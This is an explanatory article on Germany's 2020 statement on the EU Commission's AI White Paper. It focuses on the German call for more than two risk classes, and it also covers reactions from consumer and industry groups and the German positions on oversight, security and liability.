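# Germany's 2020 response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI

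## The White Paper and the German ideas that preceded the response

The German Federal Government's *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland zum Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* is a 28-page response, written in 2020, to the European Commission's plans for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). *Stellungnahme* means a formal statement of position, and *Weißbuch* means white paper. The government welcomed the plans in principle. The Commission was considering new legal duties only for "high-risk" uses of AI, which would divide all uses into two classes. The government's main request was for more than two classes, with requirements suited to the risk in each.

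The European Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU), and with few exceptions only it can propose EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, then amend a proposal and adopt or reject it. Before drafting a law, the Commission sometimes publishes a white paper, a policy document that sets out options and has no legal force. It often also holds a public consultation, in which national governments, companies, private citizens and anyone else can send in comments for a fixed period. The Commission normally publishes these comments. For a member state, the consultation is an early chance to influence a text that its ministers will later have to negotiate in the Council.

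The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's new president and a German minister until 2019, had announced in her political guidelines a coordinated European approach to the human and ethical implications of AI. The first half of the White Paper, "ecosystem of excellence", collects measures on research, skills and investment, and the second, "ecosystem of trust", outlines a possible legal framework. A separate report on safety and liability accompanied the paper. The White Paper does not cover military uses of AI.

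The consultation opened with the White Paper's publication. The European Commission later extended the deadline from 19 May to 14 June 2020, which gave respondents almost four months. *Risikoregulierung der KI* (Orwat, Folberth and colleagues, 2020), a set of comments from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has the date of the extended deadline on its title page.

### The two-part test

Much EU law already applied to AI in 2020, including rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety, but the European Commission saw gaps. It was unclear whether product safety law covered software sold on its own. General safety law covered products but not services, so it left out AI-based services in health, finance or transport. It also focused on the point when a product reaches the market, although software changes afterwards through updates and, in some systems, further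 learning. Several member states were considering their own AI laws, and the Commission feared that differing national rules would make it harder for companies to sell AI systems across the single market.

The White Paper concluded that a new law specifically on AI might be necessary. The European Commission did not want to burden every use of the technology, least of all in small firms, so it proposed to reserve the new requirements, in principle, for high-risk applications. An application would generally count as high-risk only if it met two conditions, one about its sector and one about its intended use.

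An application would meet the sector condition if it was used in a sector where the typical activities make significant risks likely. The law would list all such sectors. The European Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, migration, border control, the judiciary, social security and employment services. The Commission would review the list periodically and amend it where necessary.

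The use condition concerns what the application does within a listed sector. The European Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare may well belong on the list, but a flaw in the scheduling software will not normally create a risk large enough to justify legislation. A use could be judged by its impact on those affected. It might meet the condition if it has legal or similarly significant effects on the rights of a person or company, if it can cause injury, death or significant damage, or if people cannot reasonably avoid its effects.

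The European Commission expected this combination to keep the law targeted and to give companies legal certainty, since a firm outside the listed sectors would know at once that the new requirements did not apply to it. But the requirements would also not apply to a dangerous use in an unlisted sector, because it would meet only the use condition and not the sector condition.

For some such cases the European Commission provided exceptions, which would count as high-risk in any sector:

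- The use of AI in recruitment, and in other situations that affect workers' rights. Here the European Commission pointed to the importance of such decisions for individuals and to existing EU law on equality in employment.
- Remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance technologies. Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance from bodily features, for example by comparing the faces in a public square with a database. It differs from authentication, in which a system checks whether one person is who they claim to be, as automated passport gates do at airports.

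The European Commission presented these exceptions as examples and left room for more, in particular for applications that affect consumer rights. The German government later cited the need for exceptions as a reason to rethink the test. The exception for remote biometric identification did not ban the technology, and the Commission announced a broad European debate about the circumstances, if any, that might justify its use in public places.

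High-risk applications would have to meet six kinds of requirements, covering training data, the keeping of records and data, information for users and others, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and particular applications such as remote biometric identification. Before an application went on the market, a conformity assessment would check that it met at least some of these requirements.

The European Commission proposed a voluntary quality label for AI applications that were not high-risk. To receive it, a company would follow the high-risk requirements or a similar set written for the labelling scheme. Customers could then recognise its product as trustworthy. The requirements would be binding once a company chose to use the label. A company that did not take part would remain subject only to existing law, even if its product fell just short of the high-risk threshold.

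### The Data Ethics Commission's five levels

Germany's Data Ethics Commission (*Datenethikkommission*), an expert body unconnected with the European Commission, had already recommended a finer scale. The federal government set it up on 18 July 2018 and gave it a year to develop ethical standards and concrete recommendations. The government had promised to take up the results in the key points for its national AI strategy. The federal data protection commissioner's page *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (BfDI, 2019) dates the final report to 23 October 2019, four months before the White Paper. In a later update of the strategy, the German Federal Government (2020) counted 75 recommendations in the report.

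The government had asked the German Data Ethics Commission about algorithmic prediction and decision-making, AI, and data. In the summary of its report, *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission*, the commission explained that it did not write rules for AI alone because it regarded AI as one form of algorithmic system among others, with many of the same ethical and legal properties. On this view, a system's effect matters more than the technique it uses. A simple formula that decides who receives a loan can harm an applicant as much as a neural network can.

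The members also distinguished systems by how much of a decision they leave to people. In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides using information an algorithm has calculated. In an algorithm-driven decision, the algorithm's output limits the choices a person can really make. In an algorithm-determined decision, no person takes part in the individual case.

The German Data Ethics Commission (2019) held that ethical principles could not replace legislation, especially where fundamental rights require a decision by an elected legislature. But it also warned that rigid and detailed laws could slow innovation in Germany so much that it no longer kept up with developments abroad. It therefore proposed matching the strictness of regulation to the risk, and its report listed "risk-adapted regulation and effective oversight of algorithmic systems" among its guiding ideas.

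The measure of risk was a system's potential for harm, which combines the likelihood of damage with its severity. A mild but frequent harm can therefore call for regulation, and so can a rare but grave one. The scheme has five levels:

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, publication of a risk assessment, reporting to supervisory authorities, and controls and audits after the system is in use |
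| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures, such as approval before the system goes into use |
| 4 | Serious | Additional measures, such as a live interface through which authorities can monitor the system continuously |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

The measures accumulate from level 2 to level 4, so a system that needs prior approval is also subject to transparency duties and audits. The experts drew the scheme as a "criticality pyramid" with a broad base. In a presentation of its position, the German Data Ethics Commission (2021) emphasised that most algorithmic systems need no regulation. The five levels were meant to separate systems that a two-class scheme would treat alike.

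The Data Ethics Commission wanted this scheme in EU law. According to a summary by the consumer federation vzbv (2019), the commission's recommendations called on the European legislator to adopt a regulation on algorithmic systems with horizontal rules, which apply across all sectors. These rules would cover the design and admissibility of systems, the rights of individuals, transparency, technical specifications and the structure of supervision, and sector-specific rules would add the detail. An EU regulation applies in every member state without national laws to put it into effect.

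Fortune (2019) noted that German rules had influenced the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, and said German proposals on AI would probably influence EU law too.

The White Paper also based regulation on risk, but its design differed from that of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The Data Ethics Commission graded each system by its potential for harm in any sector, whereas the White Paper's two-part test began with a list of sectors. The closest match was level 3 of the German scheme, where approval before use resembled the conformity assessment that the European Commission proposed for high-risk applications. Levels 2 and 4 had no clear counterpart, because an application under the White Paper either had to meet the full set of requirements or faced no new ones. The White Paper also contained no class of prohibited systems.

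### The German statement

The government published its response on the website of its national AI strategy. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour had developed that strategy together, according to the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The response is in the name of the federal government as a whole rather than any ministry. The government was then a coalition of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) under Chancellor Angela Merkel.

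The parliamentary groups of the same parties commented separately in a motion of 8 September 2020, the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020). Its subtitle also contains the words "Stellungnahme zum Weißbuch", so the two documents are easy to confuse.

The government's statement is undated, but it was written no later than 1 July 2020, when Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) covered it, citing the news website Euractiv. Justicia's *Germany calls for tightened AI regulation at EU level* (2020) followed a day later. The consultation had closed on 14 June, 17 days before the Global Government Forum report. In December 2020 the German Federal Government wrote that it had taken part in the consultation "in the form of a statement", which suggests but does not prove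 that it met the deadline. The press may have noticed the statement only two weeks after it was submitted, or the government may have sent it late.

The timing of the press reports gave the response some extra weight, because on 1 July Germany also took over the presidency of the Council, which meant chairing most meetings of the member states' ministers for six months. In *Regierungserklärung von Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel zur deutschen EU-Ratspräsidentschaft*, Merkel (2020) had told the Bundestag on 18 June that the whole government looked forward to the presidency.

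The German Federal Government did not mention the Data Ethics Commission by name in its 28-page response. It said only, near the end, that proposals from other experts could enter the discussion. Its position still closely resembles that of the Data Ethics Commission. The government wanted risk classes to reflect the amount and likelihood of damage, which is how the Data Ethics Commission defined potential for harm, and it wanted no specific controls on applications without such potential. It did not adopt the Data Ethics Commission's division into five classes.

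The statement follows the layout of the European Commission's documents. Part 1 deals with research and investment, and Part 2 with regulation. Part 3 responds to the report on safety and liability that accompanied the White Paper. Parts 2 and 3 take up about 20 of the 28 pages.

In Part 1, the German Federal Government supported the proposed measures and called for enough money for AI in the EU's next long-term budget, especially in the Digital Europe programme. It offered GAIA-X, a Franco-German project for a decentralised European data infrastructure, as a foundation that other member states could help develop. It also asked for a wider network of digital innovation hubs for small and medium-sized firms, and objected to any limit of one hub per country because larger states need several to reach firms in all their regions.

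## The dispute over how to classify risk

The German Federal Government's main criticism of the White Paper is in section C of Part 2, on the scope of a future EU law on AI. The government agreed with the European Commission that the strictness of the rules should depend on risk, to keep them proportionate. It wanted the law to cover both products and services, whether companies, private individuals or public authorities use them. But it disagreed with the Commission about how many risk classes there should be and how to identify high-risk systems. These questions are independent, since a law could keep the list of sectors and still sort the uses within it into five classes instead of two.

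### The government's argument

The German government considered a scheme with more than two risk levels appropriate because of gaps in existing law. The European Commission had acknowledged that neither general nor sector-specific EU legislation covers certain aspects of AI, yet it intended to leave every application below the high-risk threshold to that legislation. The government called it "questionable" whether existing rules would be enough for these applications. For example, neither general product safety law nor the new requirements would apply to an AI-based service of moderate risk.

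The gap below the threshold could also be closed without adding a risk class. The European Commission was also considering changes to existing laws, and a change to product safety law, for example, could affect AI of every risk level. The German government supported a review of those laws and made the need for new AI-specific legislation depend on the outcome. It was therefore more definite about the number of risk classes than about whether a new law was necessary.

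The government's second argument was about the two-part test, which leaves out risky uses in unlisted sectors. The government agreed that the European Commission's exceptions, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, deserve special attention. But it said the need for exceptions was a reason to reconsider the definition of high risk and, if necessary, extend it. It did not offer a replacement.

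The European Commission left room for further exceptions without giving criteria for them, so a company in an unlisted sector could not be sure that its product would stay outside the law. This strengthens the objection to the general rule. Exceptions alone would not prove the rule wrong, since many laws have them.

The consumer federation vzbv had developed this point in its May 2020 comments on the White Paper. It argued that authorities would need three sets of criteria: one for high-risk sectors, one for high-risk uses within them, and one for high-risk uses everywhere else. Because the last set would have to work in any sector, it would also work in the listed sectors and make the other two sets redundant. vzbv proposed a single set of criteria for the whole economy, with sector-specific rules to follow later. The government's wording allows for that solution but does not commit the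 government to it.

The government asked the European Commission to work with the member states on a classification to replace the two-class scheme. It wanted risks graded by the amount and likelihood of possible damage, and each system judged in its specific context of use. It also wanted those applying the law to be able to classify a system without great difficulty. It said that applications with no potential for harm should face no specific control, that the scheme should take account of public and individual benefits, and that legislators should consider exemptions for research and development.

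In Part 3, the government again addressed risk classification, calling a differentiated scheme an essential condition for effective approval and control. It did not say how many classes it wanted beyond "more than two", where the boundaries between them should lie, or which systems belonged in each. Its wish to draft the scheme jointly with other member states may partly explain these omissions, since a finished German model would have left those states little to contribute. The omissions also made the proposal hard to assess, because the burden of a middle risk class depends on which systems belong in it and which duties come with it.

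### What counts as AI and as harm

Any risk classification applies only to systems that the law treats as AI. The German Federal Government wanted a definition that covers as many AI applications as possible. It considered the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body to the European Commission, a good starting point, but thought the group's definition needed to be more precise before a law could use it. The group defined AI systems as human-designed software, possibly combined with hardware, that pursues a complex goal by gathering data about its environment, interpreting the data and choosing the best action. These systems may follow symbolic rules or learn a numeric model.

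vzbv considered this definition too narrow. It also mentions systems that adapt their behaviour after analysing the effects of earlier actions, and vzbv feared that a company could avoid the law by arguing that its product does not adapt. The expert group wrote only that AI systems "can" adapt, so the danger seems limited. vzbv preferred the term "algorithm-based decision-making", which is close to the "algorithmic systems" of the Data Ethics Commission.

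The German internet industry association eco (2020) warned in *Positionspapier zum Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* that the White Paper's definition of AI was too broad, and that its rules would in effect cover every algorithm-based application that processes data, and so most software already in use. The government's preference for a broad definition makes its lowest risk class more important, because if the law treats much ordinary software as AI, the classification has to exempt the harmless part from further duties.

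The government also wanted the law to protect a wide range of interests: life and health, property, democratic processes, the environment, the climate, and participation in society and the economy. The White Paper had emphasised safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights. Some of the interests on the government's list can be harmed without much measurable damage to any one user, for instance by a system that distorts political debate. For the climate and the environment, the government saw opportunities as well as risks, and it hoped that European AI would contribute to the European Green Deal, the EU's programme for climate neutrality.

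vzbv had asked for a similar extension. Its example was price discrimination against single parents, where each family might lose a small amount but the group as a whole a great deal. It also wanted the law to name financial losses explicitly, including refused access to a market and poor credit conditions. The European Commission's phrase "significant material or immaterial damage" might already cover such losses, but it does not say so. The German statement goes some way to meet this demand, because *Vermögen*, the word translated here as property, includes money as well as physical possessions.

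### The case for a narrow high-risk class

The European Commission had defended its two-part test as a way to limit the burden on companies and give them legal certainty. A scale with several classes would make legal certainty harder to achieve, because companies and authorities could disagree about each boundary between classes.

The use condition was also open to dispute. The Centre for European Policy's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a brief from a Freiburg think tank, approved of limiting binding duties to high-risk AI because this avoided the negative effects of strict regulation. But it found the definition too imprecise, since the European Commission had not explained when a risk is "significant". AlgorithmWatch's *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* called the relevant paragraph "slightly tautological". That paragraph defines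 an application as high-risk if it carries significant risks in a sector where significant risks can be expected.

Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, saw in principle no need for a law specifically on AI. But in its comments of 12 June 2020, it said that classifying risk by both sector and use could be a reasonable way to keep strict requirements proportionate. It argued that classifying by sector alone could lead to overregulation, and that classifying by use alone, across all sectors, could become very complex and bureaucratic.

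vzbv had claimed the opposite, that a single test for all sectors would be simpler. The two organisations were thinking of different costs. vzbv counted the sets of criteria that the law would need. Bitkom's concern makes sense if one counts the companies that would have to apply them. With a list of sectors, most companies can stop after the first question, whereas a general test requires every company that uses AI to assess what it uses it for.

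Bitkom also had doubts about the sector list. It argued that digitisation makes sectors overlap, and that listing a sector could discourage harmless uses of AI throughout it. If the European Commission could not find clear criteria for listing sectors, Bitkom wanted it to drop the sectoral approach. The government's position was similar, although it feared gaps rather than overregulation.

Bitkom was more worried about cost, and expected the proposed requirements to make many AI applications unprofitable. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most heavily on start-ups and small companies. Bitkom also warned that conformity assessments could become "massive bottlenecks" and delay product launches. By its own count, only 6 percent of German companies with more than 20 employees used AI. It wanted regulators to compare the risks of an AI system with the costs and risks of doing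 without it.

eco went further and found even the two-part test too broad. It predicted enormous barriers to entry and extra bureaucracy, and took the inclusion of the entire health, energy and transport sectors as evidence that the threshold was very low. This reading gives little weight to the use condition, which would exempt many applications within those sectors. eco wanted the law to weigh the expected benefits of a system against its risks.

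eco's paper of 18 May and Bitkom's of 12 June address only the White Paper and predate the first press reports on the German government's statement. The same is true of the Federation of German Industries' assessment of 18 June, published as BDI's *White Paper on AI of the European Commission* (2020). The associations' arguments are still relevant to the government's proposal. A wider definition of high risk would send more products through the assessments that Bitkom feared. A middle risk class with lighter duties could answer part of eco's complaint that everyday applications would face requirements suited to critical ones.

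The governing parties in the Bundestag were more cautious than their own government. Their motion of 8 September asked only for an examination of whether two classes were enough, taking into account the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations. Like the government, they wanted risk assessments to reflect both the likelihood and the severity of damage, but they also called for more precise criteria to prevent legal uncertainty and overregulation. This passage of the motion is an almost word-for-word German version of one in Bitkom's June comments, including the request for clear definitions of "significant" effects and "exceptional" cases. The drafters probably used Bitkom's paper, though both texts could be based on an earlier one. Three days after the motion, in a press statement on the Bundestag debate, Bitkom (2020) praised the call for "differentiated regulation".

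### The case for finer grades

vzbv gave a fuller reason than the government did for having several classes. If a law has only one set of requirements, it must apply the same duties to a system that could do some harm and to one that could do serious harm. The duties will be too harsh for the first or too lenient for the second. To avoid an excessive burden, legislators will then set the threshold high, and everything below it will remain without new rules. With several classes they can lower the threshold without imposing the strictest duties on every system above it.

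The federation also gave examples of risky systems outside the sectors the European Commission had mentioned. Some insurers monitor customers' behaviour and adjust their premiums accordingly, and some use AI to decide whether to pay for car repairs. Airbnb held a patent on software that estimates a guest's trustworthiness from online data, including signs of drinking or "online content with negative language". vzbv did not know whether the company used the software, but pointed out that such a system could easily make mistakes, and might, for example, classify a restaurant owner who advertises a winery as an alcoholic.

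vzbv did respond to the German statement, in an evaluation of 12 October 2020 that compared government policy with the recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission. The federation had itself been represented on that commission, so it was judging how far the government had followed advice it had helped to write. In vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), it welcomed the request for finer grading but regretted that the government had not adopted the five levels. It described the government's approach as only somewhat finer than the European Commission's, and suspected that both were under strong pressure from business.

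In July 2020, the European Economic and Social Committee also recommended revising the definition of high risk, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*. The committee advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups.

### Chivot's reading of the German statement

Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the most direct attack on the government's position. In *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea That Would Hinder the AI Economy*, published during Germany's 2020 presidency of the Council, Chivot wrote that Germany had called on the EU to abandon its proposal and wanted tougher rules for all sectors that use AI, and even for applications without significant risk.

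Chivot expected stricter rules for low-risk systems to raise costs and prices while adding little protection, because these systems pose little risk and consumer law already applies to them. Chivot also expected that more products would need a conformity assessment, which would put European companies, especially small ones, at a disadvantage, and that many applications already on sale would have to leave the market until their risks had been assessed. Chivot considered even the European Commission's own plan for conformity assessments unnecessary.

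In its statement, the German government welcomed the Commission's approach in principle and asked for changes to the classification. These were substantial because the sector list was half of the two-part test, but the government kept the idea of strict duties for high-risk systems. The statement does not support the claim that Germany wanted the proposal abandoned. The Global Government Forum's report in July that Berlin broadly agreed with the plans and wanted them tightened is closer to the text.

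The German government objected to a test that would exclude risky uses because of their sector, so its version could have applied to a shop or an insurer as well as a hospital. But classification would have depended on the risk of the particular use, so a retailer's stock-keeping software would not have faced tougher rules merely because retail was no longer exempt.

Chivot was also right that the government was considering new duties for some applications below the high-risk threshold, but it did not propose the same duties for all of them. It supported mandatory conformity assessments for high-risk systems, a voluntary label for low-risk ones, and no specific control where there was no potential for harm. It did not ask for existing products to be taken off the market. The government specified no duties for applications between the high-risk class and the voluntary label, and Chivot's concern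 about costs is hard to dismiss in that middle area.

Chivot argues that dating apps and credit scoring tools should not have to undergo the same level of scrutiny. The German government's scheme would allow this distinction by placing the two in different classes. The European Commission's two-part test might not distinguish them, because credit scoring belongs to finance or retail, and neither was among the Commission's examples of high-risk sectors.

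### An illustration: credit scoring by an online shop

An online furniture shop might use AI to predict whether customers will pay their bills, then let those with good scores pay in instalments and require those with poor scores to pay in advance. This example is invented, and neither the European Commission nor the German government classified such a case.

The first condition of the two-part test concerns the shop's sector. Retail was not among the examples, so the system would probably fail this condition. The result could change if the final list included financial services and the authorities counted payment by instalments as one. The European Commission may have had credit decisions in mind, because it used the refusal of a credit card to explain human oversight of high-risk systems. But a bank that issues credit cards is more clearly part of the financial sector than a furniture shop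 is.

If the shop did fall within a listed sector, it would still be arguable whether it met the use condition. A customer who cannot pay in instalments may have to go without a bed, and that could count as a significant effect. The shop could reply that the customer can save up or buy elsewhere. Outside the listed sectors, this argument would matter only if the European Commission created an exception for applications affecting consumer rights. Without one, the shop would face no new duties and could choose whether to apply for the voluntary label.

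Existing law, including the General Data Protection Regulation, would still apply. vzbv objected that the regulation does not govern scoring as such, or the automated preparation of decisions that people then make. According to vzbv, the government had urged the European Commission to check the regulation for gaps in this area. The shop's system therefore illustrates the government's first argument, that existing law may not be enough for an application not officially high-risk.

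Under the government's criteria, the sector would no longer determine the system's risk class. A wrong score can cost a customer money and limit participation in the economy, and both interests are on the government's list. The damage in a single case is usually small, but it is larger if the system regularly underrates people from certain districts or if many shops rely on the same score. The system clearly has some potential for harm, so it would not belong in the class without specific controls. The criteria don't determine its class more precisely than that. The government mentioned credit scoring in its introduction as one of several uses of AI that already affect many people's lives, but did not say how risky it was.

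The Data Ethics Commission's five levels give a more definite result, although they also require judgement. If the shop's score could cause some harm, it would be at level 2, and the shop would have to publish a risk assessment and accept audits. If the harm was regular or significant, it would be at level 3 and could need approval before use. A scoring company that supplied the same assessment to most online shops could do far more harm, because a customer with a wrong score would have few alternatives, so its system might belong at level 4.

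## What Berlin wanted on duties, oversight and liability

The German Federal Government was more satisfied with the White Paper's duties than with its risk classes. It welcomed all six kinds of requirements, but asked the European Commission to require more on some points, and to be more precise or require less on others.

The government also suggested common EU principles for trustworthy AI, such as transparency, non-discrimination and accessibility. It expected them to help authorities apply the detailed rules in the same way everywhere and to guide the bodies that write technical standards. It wanted a review of whether the law should contain further binding rules, such as rules on energy efficiency or bans on certain AI applications. The Data Ethics Commission had also recommended bans, but the government did not say which applications it had in mind.

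### A register and a duty to report incidents

For high-risk systems, the German Federal Government suggested a register and a vigilance system, neither of which was in the White Paper. A vigilance system is a duty to report accidents and incidents to an authority, as manufacturers of medical devices already have to do. Incident reports could reveal faults that appear only in use, which a conformity assessment before sale cannot do, and a register would help an authority find other users of the same system.

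The German government gave its proposal for a vigilance system and register one sentence, without saying who would have to report, what would count as an incident or whether the public could consult the register. It argued that police and other security agencies use high-risk AI almost exclusively because of their tasks, so the vigilance system and maintaining the register would burden them excessively. It therefore wanted one central body to keep the register for all security agencies. Elsewhere it suggested considering a central body to certify the AI systems they use.

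This would not exempt the agencies from registration. But the government did not explain how they would report incidents, although it had named the vigilance system as part of the burden. It cited workload and did not mention secrecy. If nearly all the systems in a sector are high-risk, that is also a reason to supervise the sector closely, and the government itself wrote that the use of AI by authorities with coercive powers raises particular fundamental rights questions. A central body could develop the expertise to supervise these systems well, but it could also be too close to the agencies, and the government did not address its independence.

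### Data, records and security

The European Commission had proposed requirements for training data, the examples from which a system learns. The German government wanted legislators to consider requirements for test and evaluation data too. Developers use these data to check how well a system works, and the check may miss errors caused by gaps in the training data if the test data have the same gaps. The government listed correctness, timeliness, representativeness and completeness as signs of quality, and said developers should judge them in light of a system's purpose and setting. It asked for leeway in research, where assembling a suitable data set can be part of the project.

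The German government wanted to narrow the range of situations that the data must cover. The European Commission had mentioned "all relevant scenarios needed to avoid dangerous situations". The government replied that people can only allow for risks they can recognise, and suggested limiting the duty to recognisable and realistic scenarios. This would be easier to comply with, but it would let a manufacturer argue after an unusual accident that nobody could have expected it. The government also thought inspectors would not always need access to the data, because they could sometimes judge from a system's results whether its data were balanced, provided that suitable methods for testing those results exist.

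The government mainly asked for more precise rules on record-keeping. The European Commission wanted companies to document their data and programming and, "in certain justified cases", to keep the data sets themselves for a "limited, reasonable time period". The government pointed out that the White Paper did not make clear which cases these were, and asked for a more exact definition of the period. It suggested law enforcement as one such case, because it considered the data sets indispensable there for tracing bias and wrong decisions. It also wanted companies to document successive versions of the data and software, so that inspectors could find out which version was in use at the time, and to restrict access to authorised people. vzbv regretted that the European Commission wanted companies to keep data sets only in certain cases.

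The German Federal Government was firmest about IT security. The White Paper already mentioned resilience against attacks and manipulation, but the government wanted more emphasis on it and considered a mandatory high standard indispensable for high-risk systems. It explained that AI systems often classify data by different features than a person would, which gives attackers openings that people can hardly see. It also argued that conventional security methods cannot cope with models that have millions of trainable parameters and as many possible inputs, so researchers will have to develop new methods. Systems would need protection against attackers who try to extract data or feed in corrupted data. In Part 3, the government added that AI products stay safe only if security updates follow soon after someone finds a new vulnerability.

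### Information for users and the public

The government agreed that people often cannot tell whether a product uses AI, let alone what criteria it works by. It supported the White Paper's plan to make companies provide information about a system's capabilities and limits. But it did not want this duty to require unreasonable effort or interfere disproportionately with trade secrets, and it left open exactly what companies would have to disclose.

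The German government was also cautious about requiring that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. It agreed with the European Commission that labelling duties beyond those in data protection law "may be necessary". In its October 2020 evaluation, vzbv called this too non-committal. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended a label whenever people could mistake a machine for a human, whatever the risk, and also for systems with a certain potential for harm. vzbv pointed out that many people can no longer recognise a digital voice assistant on the telephone, and argued that people can only contest an automated decision if they know that one took place. The government's wording follows the White Paper's, in which additional requirements "may be called for", so the criticism applies to both.

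vzbv also regretted that the government had not pushed for a duty to publish impact assessments. The Data Ethics Commission wanted operators of systems above a certain potential for harm to publish an analysis of the risks to privacy, health, property and equal treatment, with figures such as error rates. The assessment that the General Data Protection Regulation requires is narrower, because it deals only with the protection of personal data. vzbv's criticism is fair. The government included impact assessment in its list of principles, but it did not ask for a duty to carry one out, still less to publish it.

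The European Commission had suggested that companies disclose algorithms and training data to the authorities after an accident. The German government wanted this to be possible in other justified cases.

### Human oversight and biometric identification

The European Commission had described four forms of human oversight:

- A person approves a result before it takes effect, for example the rejection of a claim for social benefits.
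- The result takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards.
- A person monitors the system in operation and can stop it, for example with a stop button in a driverless car.
- The designers build in limits, so that a driverless car stops when visibility is poor.

The German Federal Government approved of all four forms of human oversight in the White Paper. It noted that the White Paper did not specify when the law would require each form, but did not propose a rule itself. It wanted people to be able to question a system's results and to have the final decision, unless the needs of a sector made this unsuitable, as they might in autonomous driving. It also wanted someone to be able to override the system or change how it works at any time. Taken literally, this would make a review after the event insufficient on its own.

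The government left open whether to ban remote biometric identification, writing that the debate about whether to use such systems at all was still going on. If authorities or companies were to use them, it said, legislators should first set clear requirements. This position was close to the European Commission's.

The government pointed out a gap in EU data protection law, which in principle prohibits processing biometric data to identify people but restricts only the use of the technology, not its sale. It therefore asked legislators to examine graduated rules for selling systems that consumers could run on their own mobile devices. An app that identifies strangers from a photograph would be an example. Without rules on sale, an authority might have to pursue the app's users one by one.

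### Conformity assessment and the voluntary label

The government supported mandatory conformity assessments for high-risk systems and wanted companies to repeat them after any substantial change. It agreed with the European Commission that systems that keep learning may need repeated assessments. Where EU law already requires a check, as it does for many products, the same procedure could cover AI, and legislators would only have to adapt the requirements. A manufacturer of medical devices, for instance, would not need a separate AI procedure. Other products and services might need new procedures, and the government wanted to let companies get all the necessary approvals from one office. Existing national authorities would supervise compliance, and member states without a suitable authority would have to create or empower one.

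The German Federal Government saw no need to exclude any of the requirements from the advance check from the start. This included the duty to provide information, which the European Commission doubted such a check could cover.

But the government also called these procedures slow and expensive, and proposed considering several exceptions. One was for research, including regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can test new systems under special rules. Another was for organisations that only evaluate a system, for example in a feasibility study or a laboratory; they would face a reduced check or none. The government also suggested a clause for emergencies such as a pandemic, when the public interest may call for a quick and perhaps temporary market launch. It would apply only if the risks seemed manageable. The government did not say who would judge the risks, and judging them would be difficult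 without the assessment that the clause would let developers skip.

The government welcomed the voluntary quality label for low-risk systems, with conditions. It wanted the label to be open to public authorities and associations as well as companies, and to expire so that holders would have to renew it regularly. Bodies recognised across Europe would award the label, national authorities would monitor its use, and every member state would accept labels from the others. The government also wanted enforceable penalties for holders who broke the requirements or misused the label.

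### Liability

In Part 3, on liability, the government mostly wanted to keep existing law. It agreed that people harmed by AI must have the same protection as people harmed by older technologies, but it thought liability law already provided this in principle. It gave priority to safety rules. Strict rules prevent accidents and also help establish how much safety people may expect from a product, which is the test of whether the product is defective.

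Since 1985, the EU's Product Liability Directive has made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. The German Federal Government asked for a clarification that software counts as a product, whether or not it is part of a physical object. Services would remain outside the directive.

The government also supported a review of the term "putting into circulation". Under the directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability if the defect did not exist when the product was put into circulation, a rule that fits badly with software that changes later. But for systems that learn in use, the government wanted to wait until their design and readiness for the market were foreseeable. It asked legislators to discuss whether such a product is defective at launch if it can later learn to act in ways the manufacturer did not intend.

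The German government opposed changes to the burden of proof. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. In its report on safety and liability, the European Commission warned that this could be impossible for victims who cannot see or understand the algorithm. The Commission's expert group had proposed shifting the burden in some cases, depending on how difficult or costly the proof is. The government objected that a manufacturer might then have to pay although nobody had established a defect. It argued that proof is also difficult in other fields, where courts appoint experts. It wanted no change until practical difficulties had clearly emerged, and it called for an empirical study if there were signs of them.

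This standard is hard to meet, because victims who expect to lose may never sue, so few court cases would show the difficulty. The government also admitted that opaque systems create new problems for court experts. In Part 2, it had suggested that an AI law could help people enforce their rights through presumptions and rules on the burden of proof. The two passages may concern different kinds of claims, but the government did not explain why such help would suit one kind and not the other.

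The European Commission had also asked whether operators of some AI systems should face strict liability, meaning they pay for damage without proof of fault. It had in mind machines that can endanger the public, such as driverless vehicles, drones and delivery robots. The German government found the idea understandable, and German law already makes keepers of cars and drones strictly liable. But the government wanted strict liability only where an object is particularly dangerous, the manufacturer's liability is insufficient, and people typically encounter the danger involuntarily.

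The German government argued that the danger depends on the kind of object, not on whether AI controls it. A special rule for AI could place conventional and autonomous cars under different liability rules for decades, even though they share the same roads. A pedestrian's claim would then depend on which kind of car had hit them. The government also doubted that a uniform rule would help the single market, since national rules on operators already differ for older technologies and it knew of no serious obstacles to innovation that had resulted. It concluded that harmonising national liability law was "currently not necessary" and could make that law less coherent.

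The car example is persuasive for cars, because most member states already apply strict liability to them, but it is less helpful for delivery robots, which have no conventional counterpart with settled rules. A robot on a public pavement might meet the government's three conditions, but national legislators would have to act before its victims benefited. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online summary of a later proposal, Parliament took the opposite position in a 2020 resolution that called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Axel Voss, a German member, drafted the resolution.

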